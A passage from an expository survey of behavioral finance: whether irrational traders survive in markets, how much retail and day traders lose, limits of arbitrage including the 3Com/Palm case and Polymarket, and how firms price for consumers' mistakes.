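De Long and colleagues warn that a higher average return does not guarantee survival. Like a gambler who bets everything each day, noise traders could have high average wealth and still be almost certain to end up poor. Investors in the model live for only two periods, so it can't be used to test long-run survival. Instead, De Long and colleagues asked which strategy new investors would copy. If newcomers copy whatever has recently earned more, noise traders take over when their share starts above a certain threshold. They die out when it starts below, because a small group creates little risk and rational investors therefore bet heavily against it. If dividends are also uncertain and people switch strategies slowly, noise traders remain a substantial share of the market on average. But if newcomers consider risk as well as return, the influence of noise traders shrinks.

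### Optimists who outlast rational traders

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models a market in which mistaken traders can affect prices and accumulate wealth over a long period. One trader knows the economy's average growth rate, the other is permanently wrong about it, and both consume only at the end. With log utility, the mistaken trader's share of wealth always shrinks toward zero because the rational trader holds the portfolio that grows fastest. With greater risk aversion, the rational trader invests too cautiously to grow at the fastest rate, and her share shrinks toward zero if the other trader is moderately optimistic.

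An optimist counts as moderate if he overestimates annual growth by less than 2(g − 1)s², where g is relative risk aversion (1 for log utility) and s is the standard deviation of growth. If g is 2 and s is 15%, the limit is 4.5 percentage points a year. Pessimists and optimists beyond the limit vanish. The moderate optimist wins because his demand makes consumption expensive in good times and cheap in bad times. The rational trader therefore buys more consumption for bad times and gives up some in good times, including outcomes that are quite likely.

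This result seems to depend on the traders waiting until the end to consume. In a later paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that the market selection hypothesis holds if the economy's resources or the traders' relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion was constant, and therefore bounded, in the earlier model. When traders can consume along the way, an optimist who expects high returns may feel rich and spend more now, which can cancel the advantage of his portfolio.

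The 2004 paper also showed that a trader can affect prices with very little wealth. In a one-period example, a stock pays a dividend between $0 and $1, and low dividends are unlikely. Investors with log utility value the stock at half the price of a bond that is certain to pay $1. Suppose a noise trader then enters the market. If the dividend is below one cent, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, he wants 99% of everything there is to consume. Otherwise he wants about one cent's worth. By the paper's formulas, he needs only about 3% of the market's wealth to do this, but the stock's price falls from half the bond's price to a quarter. It falls because the other investors would have almost nothing in a disaster, so they value the bond, which pays even then, much more highly relative to the stock. If the noise trader has even less wealth and bets on an even rarer disaster, the stock still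 loses about half its value.

Pessimists place similar bets in the longer model, and can influence the stock price long after they have lost nearly all their wealth. But Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, found that in an economy without a final date, traders whose share of wealth shrinks towards zero eventually stop affecting returns on the stock market or a safe bond.

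### Bets that traders cannot make

A trader who wrongly considers some events unlikely can't sell his consumption in those events if there is no market for claims on them. His mistake may then affect only how much he saves.

Suppose two workers earn $50,000 this year and have an even chance of earning $40,000 or $60,000 next year. One knows this, and the other is a pessimist who puts the chance of the lower income at 80%. Both have log utility and care equally about the two years, and the only investment is a bank account that pays no interest. The realist will save about $1,000 and the pessimist about $3,500. In a complete market, the pessimist would instead buy claims that pay off if his income falls, and on average he would lose money on them. Because he has only the bank account, he ends up with more wealth than the realist. His saving is still a mistake, because he consumes less this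 year than he would if he knew the odds.

A 2012 draft by Guerdjikova and Sciubba, *Survival with Ambiguity*, summarizes two general results on incomplete markets. Coury and Sciubba proved in 2012 that one can always construct an equilibrium in which a trader with incorrect beliefs survives. In 2010, Beker and Chattopadhyay found that a trader with correct beliefs can vanish, and that in other cases each trader's consumption repeatedly comes close to zero without anyone vanishing for good. These results show that such outcomes are possible but don't measure how often they happen. Borovička cites related work by Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, but adds that missing markets protect mistaken traders only if those traders would have placed their bad bets in them.

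Limits on borrowing can also make markets incomplete. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) simulates an economy in which households need collateral to borrow, and those with non-rational expectations survive. The simulated households also have preferences outside expected utility theory, and such preferences can keep mistaken traders in the market even when it is complete.

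### Separating risk from time

In standard expected utility models, the same number determines how much a trader dislikes risk and how much she dislikes consumption that varies from year to year. *Recursive preferences*, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, separate the two. They depart from expected utility theory because a trader who has them may care about when she learns an outcome, even if she can't act on the information.

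In Borovička's model, two traders have the same recursive preferences and differ only in their beliefs about the economy's growth. They can place any bet they like. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* derives formulas for how a trader's wealth grows when she owns almost nothing. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of 2%, relative risk aversion is 5, and an optimist overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. The table shows how many percentage points a year faster the optimist's wealth grows than an accurate trader's when the optimist owns almost nothing.

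| | Expected utility | Recursive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return from holding more stock | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Cost of volatility | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Effect on saving | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.10 | +0.04 |

The optimist saves less because she expects high returns to provide for her future. Under expected utility, her strong aversion to risk also makes her very reluctant to let consumption vary over time, so she spends much of the expected gain now and her share of wealth falls toward zero. The second column assumes that she is just as averse to risk but more willing to shift consumption between years, so her saving falls too little to cancel the extra return. If the accurate trader has almost no wealth, his wealth grows about 0.05 points a year faster than the optimist's, so both survive.

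Some traders are so willing to shift consumption over time that they save more when they expect high returns. When such a trader has almost no wealth left, prices reflect everyone else's beliefs. She disagrees with those prices, so she expects high returns from trading and saves more. Borovička calculated that someone whose beliefs are arbitrarily wrong can then coexist with someone whose beliefs are perfectly accurate. Pessimists can survive too, though under a narrower range of preferences. If both traders are extremely averse to risk, the more optimistic one ends up with nearly all the wealth. If they hardly mind risk, one of them still ends up with nearly all of it, but which one depends on chance.

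QuantEcon shows that the two traders can coexist only if they prefer to learn outcomes early. Borovička points out that much research on asset prices assumes preferences like this. Economists adopted them largely because they help to explain asset prices, which is only indirect evidence that people have them. Both traders in the model also depart from expected utility theory in the same way, so we can't use it to predict how either would fare against a coherent rival.

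### Ambiguity-averse traders

Models of ambiguity aversion do include such a rival. If an urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on either color being drawn. They act as if red and black each had a probability below one half, although one of them must come up. They are *ambiguity-averse*, meaning they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, and their choices violate expected utility theory.

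Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, studied an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, in which a trader considers a set of probabilities and judges each plan by the worst of them. Suppose she thinks the chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%. If she would be richer after heads, she acts as if the chance were 40%, and if she would be richer after tails, she acts as if it were 60%. The coin is fair, so in either case she behaves like an expected utility maximizer with wrong beliefs. The range stops mattering only if she would be equally rich after both outcomes.

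Beker's (2016) lecture slides, *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, state Condie's result exactly. Against expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs, these traders survive only if they are fully insured against all risk and the true probabilities lie strictly inside their set. They never affect prices in the long run. If the economy as a whole faces risk that doesn't go away, such as good and bad harvests, they cannot stay fully insured, so they vanish.

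In the published version of their paper, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2014) obtained a very different result for milder ambiguity aversion. Their traders calculate a plan's expected utility under each possible set of probabilities, apply a function φ to each result, and average. Suppose two sets of probabilities are equally likely to be the true one, and a plan has an expected utility of 4 under one and 16 under the other. The average is 10, but if φ is the square root, the trader averages 2 and 4 to get 3. She therefore values the plan the same as a sure 9, whose square root is also 3.

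When the economy as a whole faces risk and the true probabilities change too often for anyone to learn them, her survival depends on two quantities. Her *absolute ambiguity aversion* is −φ″/φ′. Her *prudence* towards ambiguity, which governs how much ambiguity makes her save, is −φ‴/φ″. If her ambiguity aversion falls as she becomes better off, and her prudence is more than twice her ambiguity aversion, she survives and drives out expected utility maximizers who have correct beliefs and the same patience. The square root meets both conditions, since at an expected utility of y its ambiguity aversion is 0.5/y and its prudence is 1.5/y.

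The ambiguity-averse trader has the correct beliefs too, but her caution makes her invest like someone with wrong beliefs, and she loses wealth as a result. She makes up for the loss by saving more as a precaution, especially when she is poor, so her consumption never dwindles to nothing. If her ambiguity aversion stays constant or rises as she becomes better off, the extra saving is absent or too weak, and she vanishes unless the economy as a whole faces no risk. In an economy where traders can eventually learn the probabilities, ambiguity-averse traders survive but have no lasting effect on prices.

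So incoherent traders can survive against coherent, accurate and equally patient rivals, even when everyone can bet on every risk in the economy. But the result does not show how many real investors are prudent enough to meet its condition.

### Loss-averse traders

A loss-averse investor cares about gains and losses on her stocks as well as what she can consume, and losses affect her more than gains. *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices* (Easley and Yang, 2015) models a market where such investors trade with others who have recursive preferences but no loss aversion. The loss-averse investors vanish if their portfolios are further from the log-utility portfolio than their rivals' portfolios. Under plausible assumptions, the rivals are already more cautious than someone with log utility, and loss aversion makes people more cautious still, so the loss-averse investors are further away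 and vanish.

The market does select against this behavioral bias, but slowly. In an earlier draft, Easley and Yang calculated that loss-averse investors would still have, on average, more than half of their initial share of wealth after 100 years. They lose their influence on stock prices much sooner because they stop buying stocks. A small difference in saving can also reverse the result. In one calculation, loss-averse investors took over the market when their patience parameter was 2% higher than their rivals'. Since the rivals' preferences also lie outside expected utility theory, the model does not show that coherent investors drive out incoherent ones.

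### How long does selection take?

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) examines how quickly selection works among expected utility maximizers when some are wrong about the economy's growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones vanish in the limit, but with realistic numbers Yan found this "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong may dominate the market.

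QuantEcon's simulation illustrates how slowly an accurate trader can pull ahead of an optimist. The two start with equal wealth, and the optimist overestimates annual growth by a tenth of its standard deviation. If growth were as volatile as the stock in the first example, the error would be 2 percentage points a year. The accurate trader has a 76% chance of being the richer of the two after 200 years, 87% after 500 and 94% after 1,000. New investors with mistakes of their own will arrive long before 200 years have passed.

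The table lists who survives, and against whom, under each change of assumptions.

| Assumption | Who survives | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rational investors are cautious, and noise traders do not affect prices | Noise traders who moderately underestimate risk can come to dominate rational investors | De Long and colleagues, 1991 |
| Investors must sell soon, dividends are uncertain, and newcomers copy recent returns | Noise traders remain alongside rational investors | De Long and colleagues, 1990 |
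| Traders consume only at the end and are more averse to risk than with log utility | Moderate optimists; rational traders vanish | Kogan and colleagues |
| Markets are incomplete | Mistaken traders in some cases; accurate traders can vanish | Coury and Sciubba; Beker and Chattopadhyay |
| All traders have the same recursive preferences | Mistaken and accurate traders can coexist, or either can take over | Borovička |
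| Some traders judge plans by the worst probabilities | Those traders survive against accurate expected utility maximizers only if fully insured | Condie |
| Some traders are mildly ambiguity-averse and prudent, and the economy faces lasting risk and ambiguity | The ambiguity-averse traders; accurate expected utility maximizers vanish | Guerdjikova and Sciubba |
| Some traders are loss-averse, and all are otherwise alike | Under plausible assumptions, traders with recursive preferences and no loss aversion | Easley and Yang |
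| Expected utility maximizers differ slightly in patience or risk aversion | Possibly a trader with badly wrong beliefs, against rational ones | Yan |

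## How much do real traders lose, and who gains?

Most people who trade stocks with their own money earn less than the market, and those who trade the most do the worst. More of their losses go to brokers and governments than to better traders. New traders replace many of those who quit.

### Frequent traders in the United States

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 for the average household and $19,100 for the households that traded most.

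Barber and Odean found almost no difference, before costs, between the returns of frequent traders and those of people who rarely traded. The frequent traders fell behind because each trade cost them a commission and the gap between the buying and selling price. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain why people traded so much. Overconfidence is an error rather than incoherence. Some people may also enjoy trading, in which case part of the cost pays for that enjoyment.

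The most active households nearly doubled their money, but in selection theory's terms they were on their way to vanishing. At these rates, their wealth would halve relative to the market's about every 12 years, much faster than in most of the models.

### Where the losses went in Taiwan

Records from one broker show what its clients lost but not who traded with them. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP. The paper divides this loss into four parts.

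| Part of the loss | Share | Points a year | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction taxes | 34% | 1.3 | The government |
| Commissions | 32% | 1.2 | Brokers |
| Losses on the trades themselves | 27% | 1.0 | Institutions |
| Moving in and out of the market at bad times | 7% | 0.3 | Mostly institutions |

Only the last two rows, about a third of the total, are transfers to other traders. The government taxed trades whether they were wise or foolish. Commissions pay for an ordinary service, as did the taxi fares of the woman who kept moving between three cities. A broker who encourages pointless trading profits from the client's mistake, but the totals don't show how much commission income came from this.

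Institutions such as investment funds and insurers gained 1.5 percentage points a year. Nearly all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price already on offer to trade at once. Someone who names a price and waits may miss the trade, but is less likely to overpay. Aggressive orders aren't always mistakes, since a person selling shares in a hurry to pay a hospital bill may reasonably accept a poor price.

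### Day traders who leave and are replaced

Day traders buy and sell the same asset within a day, so they pay trading costs far more often than most investors. *Do Individual Day Traders Make Money?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2004) found that more than eight in ten day traders in Taiwan lost money in a typical six-month period. A small group with good records continued to do well.

*Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) tracked everyone who took up day trading in Brazilian stock index futures between 2013 and 2015, just under 20,000 people. About 92% gave up before they had traded on 300 days. Of those who lasted longer, 97% lost money, and only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage.

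People who traded for longer were more likely to lose money. Finance Magnates, a trade news site, reports that roughly 30% of those who traded for a single day made a profit, compared with 3% of those who traded for more than 300. We would expect this if the average trade loses money, because good luck can outweigh a small disadvantage for a day but rarely for a year. Chague and colleagues found no evidence that people learned to trade better with experience. The most successful trader averaged only $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, that average would be about two standard errors above zero, and among more than a thousand people a few would do as well by chance.

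Losing money doesn't reliably make day traders quit. *What Makes Day Traders Give Up?* (LeCompte) summarizes a 2023 paper by Chague and three colleagues on 39,744 Brazilian day traders. Their decisions to quit depended on whether they had made money on their last day and how often they had done so before. The size of their losses did not seem to matter. A trader who makes $50 on each of nine days and loses $600 on the tenth is $150 poorer, but he has won 90% of the time and may well carry on. *Do Day Traders Rationally Learn About Their Ability?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2010) found that unprofitable day traders in Taiwan were more likely to quit, though many kept trading after losing money for a long time.

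Even if everyone who loses money eventually quits, the mistake can persist in the market because new people keep arriving. Suppose 1,000 people take up day trading every month, stay for six months on average and lose $300 a month each. At any time there will be about 6,000 of them, together losing $1.8 million a month. If they learned to quit in half the time, the group would shrink to 3,000, but it would disappear only if people stopped joining. The models in which less accurate traders vanish leave out these newcomers.

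Day trading made up more than a fifth of all stock trading in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999, despite the losses. Newcomers can't account for all of this trading, because about 1% of individual investors did half of it. The market therefore seems to have had both a steady supply of beginners and a core of heavy traders who stayed.

### Why an obvious mispricing can last

If foolish buyers push a price too high, better-informed traders should be able to profit by selling to them until the price is right again. Arbitrage means buying something and selling the same thing for more at the same moment. In textbooks, it needs no capital and carries no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that real arbitrage nearly always needs capital and usually carries risk, and that a small number of specialists do most of it with other people's money.

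Suppose a fund manager invests her clients' money in an asset that is worth $100 but sells for $80. Noise traders then become more pessimistic, and the price drops to $60. The asset now offers a gain of 67% instead of 25%, so she would like to buy more. But her clients see that she has lost a quarter of their money. They can't tell whether she was unlucky or wrong, and some withdraw. She has to sell at $60 to pay them, which pushes the price down further. Arbitrage can therefore fail just when prices are furthest from what assets are worth.

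An arbitrageur's judgment of what an asset is worth may also be mistaken. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, examined a case in which the prices were clearly wrong even without such a judgment. On March 2, 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of its handheld computer subsidiary, Palm, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

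Palm closed that day at $95.06, which implied a price of at least $145 for 3Com, but 3Com closed at $81.81. An investor could buy 152.5 Palm shares for about $14,500, or pay $8,181 for 100 shares of 3Com and get the same number of Palm shares later. The 3Com shares also included a stake in a profitable business that held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The prices implied that this business was worth minus $22 billion. Newspapers pointed out the anomaly the next day, but the implied value took 48 trading days to become positive.

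To profit safely, a trader had to buy 3Com and *short* Palm, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and later buying shares back to return. Buying 3Com alone was dangerous. Its price fell 41% from the first day to the day after 3Com announced the handover date, while Palm's fell 69%.

Few people could borrow Palm shares. Brokers and institutions had generally agreed not to lend them right after the sale, and many of the other shares were in small investors' accounts, which the lending market barely reached. Those who did find shares paid up to 35% a year to borrow them, by one estimate, and the lender could demand them back at any time. In mid-March, investors could also bet against Palm with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price later. But the Palm price implied by options expiring in November was already 29% below the stock market price, a gap equivalent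 to a borrowing cost of about 47% a year.

Short selling did narrow the gap as more shares became available. Short positions rose from 19% of the publicly traded Palm shares in the first month to a peak of 148%, which was possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. Lamont and Thaler looked at 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000 and found six in which the parent company was clearly priced below the value of its holding in the subsidiary. In one, the mispricing lasted for the first 132 days of trading. Someone who could have borrowed shares freely would have earned about 10% a month from such cases. Lamont made some money through options, but he and Thaler suspect that the opportunities were small.

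The difficulty of shorting Palm explains why its price didn't fall, but not why anyone paid it. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares that they could have obtained more cheaply through 3Com. A buyer who knew both prices and the terms of the handover but still chose Palm paid more and got less. A buyer who had never looked at 3Com was uninformed rather than incoherent.

### Prices that do not add up

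Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a given event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Exactly one candidate will win, so a set of contracts on all of them is certain to pay $1. If the set costs $0.95, anyone who buys it makes a Dutch book against the market, gaining $0.05 whoever wins.

Arbitrage need not be a Dutch book against any trader in the market. Suppose only Xu and Young are running. Grace believes that Xu has a 45% chance and Young 55%, and sells a contract on Xu for $0.45. Henry believes that each has a 50% chance, and sells a contract on Young for $0.50. Both are coherent, but an arbitrageur can profit from their disagreement by buying both contracts, which makes five cents whoever wins. Grace and Henry together must lose those five cents, but neither faces a certain loss, because Grace gains if Young wins and Henry gains if Xu does.

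In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) looked for trades like this on Polymarket, a large prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. They estimated that arbitrageurs made $39.6 million on contracts that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million came from sets of contracts on mutually exclusive outcomes, such as rival candidates, and $10.6 million from paired "yes" and "no" contracts on a single outcome. Logically linked contracts in separate markets yielded only about $95,000. The most successful account made $2 million, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total.

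The true figure is probably far lower. Saguillo and colleagues treated an account's purchases as a single arbitrage if they were made within a window of up to an hour. A trader who bought "yes" and then bought "no" 20 minutes later, after the price had moved, could count as an arbitrageur even if he had taken a risk in between. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only complete sets bought within ten minutes, or sets that a trader assembled within about ten seconds and exchanged through a Polymarket tool. They found $291,424 for the same year. They also left out paired "yes" and "no" contracts. Polymarket shows the same offers from both sides, so the two prices can hardly be inconsistent. In a week of data they found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to data-feed errors.

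Over a longer period, Gebele and colleagues put the total at $1.12 million. Ten accounts made about three-quarters of the profit from the exchange tool. The typical profit per use fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026, which suggests arbitrageurs were competing harder.

How fast a gap closes depends on whether traders can cash out before the result. If the contracts on all the candidates cost more than $1 together, a trader can buy the opposite contracts and use the tool to turn them into cash immediately. If they cost less than $1, the trader can buy the set but has to wait for the result to be paid. In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 gaps of the first kind and 2,098 of the second. Among the gaps whose duration they could measure exactly, the median was 8 seconds for the first kind (only five gaps) and 16 seconds for the second.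 But 59% of the gaps in this analysis lasted at least 50 minutes, too long to measure exactly within the hour-long samples. A set that costs $0.98 and pays $1 in six months earns about 4% a year, so a trader might do as well with a savings account.

Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked the offers available during 173 basketball games. In 75 million snapshots, they found seven usable gaps between the two sides of a single market, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Gaps between linked markets were more common. For example, a bet that the favorite wins and a bet that the underdog doesn't lose by more than one point sometimes cost less than $1 together, though at least one of them must pay $1. There were 290 such gaps, mostly near the end of games, and they lasted a median of 16 seconds. The snapshots were several seconds apart, so the study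 missed many shorter gaps. The median return was about 1%, but in 77% of cases the offers covered an average of about 15 contracts, so a successful arbitrageur would typically have made around 15 cents.

Larger gaps can last when traders have to work across platforms. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) finds persistent price differences between equivalent contracts on different platforms, because traders can't cancel one against the other. Some platforms also limit how much anyone can bet, and PredictIt allowed each trader to invest only $850. In the month before the 2024 US presidential election, Donald Trump's chance of winning averaged 53% on PredictIt and 57% to 60% on exchanges without such a limit, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Someone who spent the full $850 on Trump at PredictIt and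 bet against him elsewhere could have locked in roughly $60 to $110, before fees.

Most of the money people lose on Polymarket has little to do with prices that don't add up. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* reports that the same study found that 69% of accounts lost money. As in Taiwan, the winners tended to name a price and wait, while the losers accepted prices already on offer.

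*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines traders who win by manipulating the result that decides who gets paid. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated rounds of betting, several times the profit that Gebele and colleagues found arbitrageurs had made from inconsistent prices. These ordinary traders were exploited, but even perfectly coherent beliefs would not have protected them.

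## How do firms profit from consumers' mistakes?

A company can offer everybody the same contract and make its money from the customers who misjudge it. It doesn't have to find an inconsistent person and lead them through a series of trades, as the dealer in a money pump does. Behavioral industrial organization, a branch of economics, studies how firms set prices and design products when some customers make predictable mistakes. In its best-known models, people overestimate their self-control, overlook part of a price, or are too sure of how much of a service they will use. Competition often forces firms to pass the resulting profit on to customers, but not always to the ones who made the mistake.

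### Gyms, bars and present bias

A person with present bias gives extra weight to immediate rewards, so she later reverses plans she makes today. Economists call her naive if she doesn't foresee this and sophisticated if she does. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) worked out the most profitable contract for a firm whose customers have this bias. The firm charges less than its cost per use if the effort comes first and the benefit later, as at a gym, and more than its cost if the pleasure comes first, as with credit card spending.

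Suppose a gym member has ten chances a month to go. Each visit costs the gym $4 and brings her health benefits worth $20 later. The effort of going varies, and she would pay between $0 and $20 to avoid it, with every amount equally likely. When she signs up, she wants to go whenever the effort is below $16, because the $20 benefit then exceeds her effort plus the gym's $4. That would be eight visits a month on average. But on the day, she counts the later benefit at only 80% of its value, or $16. If the gym charges her its cost of $4 per visit, she goes only when the effort is below $12, which averages six visits a month.

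The gym can correct this by making visits free and charging a monthly fee of $32 to cover its costs. She will then go eight times, as she wanted. Membership is worth $64 a month to her after subtracting her effort and the fee, compared with $60 if she pays by the visit. A sophisticated customer chooses the flat fee because she knows it commits her to going more often.

A naive customer instead likes the flat fee because she expects to go all ten times, which would be worth $100 to her before the fee. If the gym has no local rival, it can charge her almost $100, but she will go only eight times and get $96 of value. A sophisticated customer would refuse to pay more than $96. If several gyms compete, the fee falls to $32 and the naive customer loses nothing in this example.

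The same reasoning leads a bar to charge more per drink. Suppose a drink causes a hangover that costs the drinker $10 tomorrow, but in the bar she counts it as only $8. Adding $2 to the price makes her drink as much as she planned to. A sophisticated customer would accept the higher price if the bar charged less at the door. A naive one expects to buy few drinks, so she hardly considers their price.

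DellaVigna and Malmendier also predict that firms will make contracts hard to cancel and charge some of the fees later. A naive customer expects to cancel before those fees are due, but then puts it off.

### Loans for people who expect to repay quickly

Competition may not protect a naive borrower the way it protected the naive gym member. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) studies lenders who make no profit but whose naive customers are still worse off than sophisticated ones.

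Suppose each dollar a borrower receives is worth $1 to her, and repaying x dollars in one month is a burden worth x²/200 dollars, so each extra dollar she repays that month hurts more than the last. If the interest rate is zero, her best loan is $200, which she repays at $100 a month for two months. The burden is $50 each month, so the loan leaves her $100 better off. A sophisticated borrower will get this loan, with a repayment schedule she can't change.

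Lenders can attract a naive borrower with a loan of $225 and a choice of two schedules:

- repay $150 next month and nothing after that;
- repay $100 next month and $125 the month after.

When she signs, the first schedule looks better because its burden is $112.50, compared with $128.13 for the second. But next month she counts the following month's burden at only 80%, so the second schedule also feels like a burden of $112.50. The lender then needs to offer only a tiny incentive to make her choose the second schedule. She puts off paying $50 and owes $125 a month later.

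The borrower takes too large a loan because she underestimates how burdensome repaying will be, and lenders use the income from late repayment to offer bigger loans. Her lender provides $225 and gets $225 back, so it only breaks even. The loan leaves her about $97 better off instead of $100. If she gave later burdens only 50% weight, she would borrow $300 and gain only $50. Nobody receives what she loses, so the loss is waste rather than exploitation.

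Even if the borrower overestimates her self-control only slightly, she plans to repay early but ends up repaying late. This happens, for example, if she expects to count later burdens at 81% of their full weight but actually counts them at 80%. A borrower who underestimates her self-control loses nothing.

Lenders usually can't tell which borrowers are naive. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that in that case, naive and sophisticated borrowers with the same expectations sign the same contract. The lender loses money on the sophisticated borrowers, who repay early on cheap terms, and makes up the loss from the naive ones, who pay the penalty for delay. Credit cards work in much the same way. A customer who clears the whole balance each month gets free credit and perhaps airline miles. On most cards at the time, a customer who left even $1 unpaid owed interest on every purchase.

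Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest banning large penalties for small delays. If a borrower can put off repaying $10 for a small fee, a slight misjudgment of her self-control leads to only a slight mistake. They compare the ban to rules the United States adopted in 2008 and 2009 for mortgages and credit cards. Sophisticated borrowers would lose part of their subsidy, and naive borrowers think they are sophisticated, so all borrowers in the model would oppose the ban in advance.

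### The hidden price of a hotel room

A customer with perfect self-control can still overlook part of a price. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, asked why firms hide fees that they could advertise for free. A shrouded attribute is a fee or feature that a seller hides and some buyers overlook when they choose. If every buyer were rational, hiding fees would not work, because buyers would assume that hidden fees were high, so firms with lower fees would reveal them.

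Suppose a room costs a hotel $100 to provide. Extras such as parking and phone calls cost it nothing, and it sells them for $20. Half the guests are naive. They compare hotels by room price alone and buy the extras once they arrive. The other half are sophisticated and don't buy the extras. They might bring their own phone and take a taxi, for example, which takes effort they would pay up to $5 to avoid.

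The hotel earns $20 from half its guests, an average of $10 per guest, so competition pushes the room price down to $90. Naive guests pay $110 in total, while sophisticated guests pay $90 and put in effort worth $5, for a total of $95. The hotel makes $10 on each naive guest and loses $10 on each sophisticated one.

A rival now opens that charges $100 for the room and nothing for extras, and it advertises the trick its competitors are using. Guests who miss the advertisement compare $100 with $90 and stay at the old hotel. Guests who understand it learn to avoid the extras, which lowers their total cost at the old hotel to $95, so they stay too. The advertisement saves these guests $15 each but wins the rival no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The old hotel can't get rid of the sophisticated guests, because raising the room price would drive away the naive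 ones.

The result depends on how many guests are naive. If their share is *a*, competition sets the room price at 100 − 20*a* dollars, and avoiding the extras brings a guest's total to 105 − 20*a*. She prefers the hotel with hidden charges only if her total there is less than $100, which requires more than a quarter of guests to be naive. If only a tenth were naive, the room would cost $98 and avoiding the extras would bring her total to $103, so the honest hotel could attract her. Hotels would then advertise the price of their extras and charge no more than $5 for them, since a higher price would make guests avoid them. The room would cost $95 and everyone would pay $100 in total.

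Hidden prices also waste resources. The extras cost the hotel nothing, yet half the guests go to $5 of trouble to avoid them. Low room prices add to the waste by attracting people who value the room at less than it costs to provide. A sophisticated traveler who thinks the room is worth $97 will book it because she bears only $95, including her effort to avoid the extras, but her stay uses $100 of the hotel's resources and $5 of her effort. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015), in *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*, argue that this distortion may be massive among American credit card users.

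Some evidence suggests that buyers overlook such costs. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life, and on Hewlett-Packard's website the cost of printing took more clicks to reach than any other information about the printer. But a buyer not knowing a price doesn't prove that the seller hid it, since some prices are hard to find or explain.

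Customers can also learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite data in which bank customers paid less in fees the longer they had held an account. But new customers keep arriving, as in day trading, and firms can invent new fees. One card issuer charged no interest on debts transferred from other cards, but applied repayments to those debts first. Customers who also shopped with the card kept owing interest on their new purchases until they had repaid the whole transferred debt. A sophisticated customer could get a free loan by transferring a debt and never buying anything with the card.

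### Phone plans for people who are too sure

Many phone companies used to charge a monthly fee that included a fixed number of minutes, and a high price for each extra minute. Economists call this a three-part tariff. The high price for extra minutes is puzzling because standard pricing theory predicts that competition drives the price of a minute down to its cost, and that even a monopolist charges its heaviest users the least for an extra minute. *Selling to Overconfident Consumers* (Grubb, 2009) explains the tariff by assuming that customers are too sure how much they will talk. They may be right about their average use but underestimate how much it varies.

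In Grubb's example, a company pays $50 a month plus 5 cents a minute to serve each customer. Customers are equally likely to want to talk for 100, 400 or 700 minutes. They value each minute up to that amount at 45 cents and any further minutes at nothing. If customers know these odds, competing companies can do no better than charge a $50 fee and 5 cents a minute.

Now suppose every customer is certain that she will want exactly 400 minutes. The company's best contract then includes 400 free minutes and charges 45 cents for each one after that. The customer is certain she will use the minutes between 100 and 400, so making them free instead of charging 5 cents each looks to her like a saving of $15. The company knows that she will use them only two-thirds of the time, so it expects to give up $10. If it adds $15 to the monthly fee, she thinks she is no worse off and the company gains $5 a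 month on average. She is also certain that she won't use the minutes between 400 and 700, so she doesn't care what they cost. Raising their price from 5 to 45 cents brings the company an extra $120 in one month out of three, or $40 a month on average.

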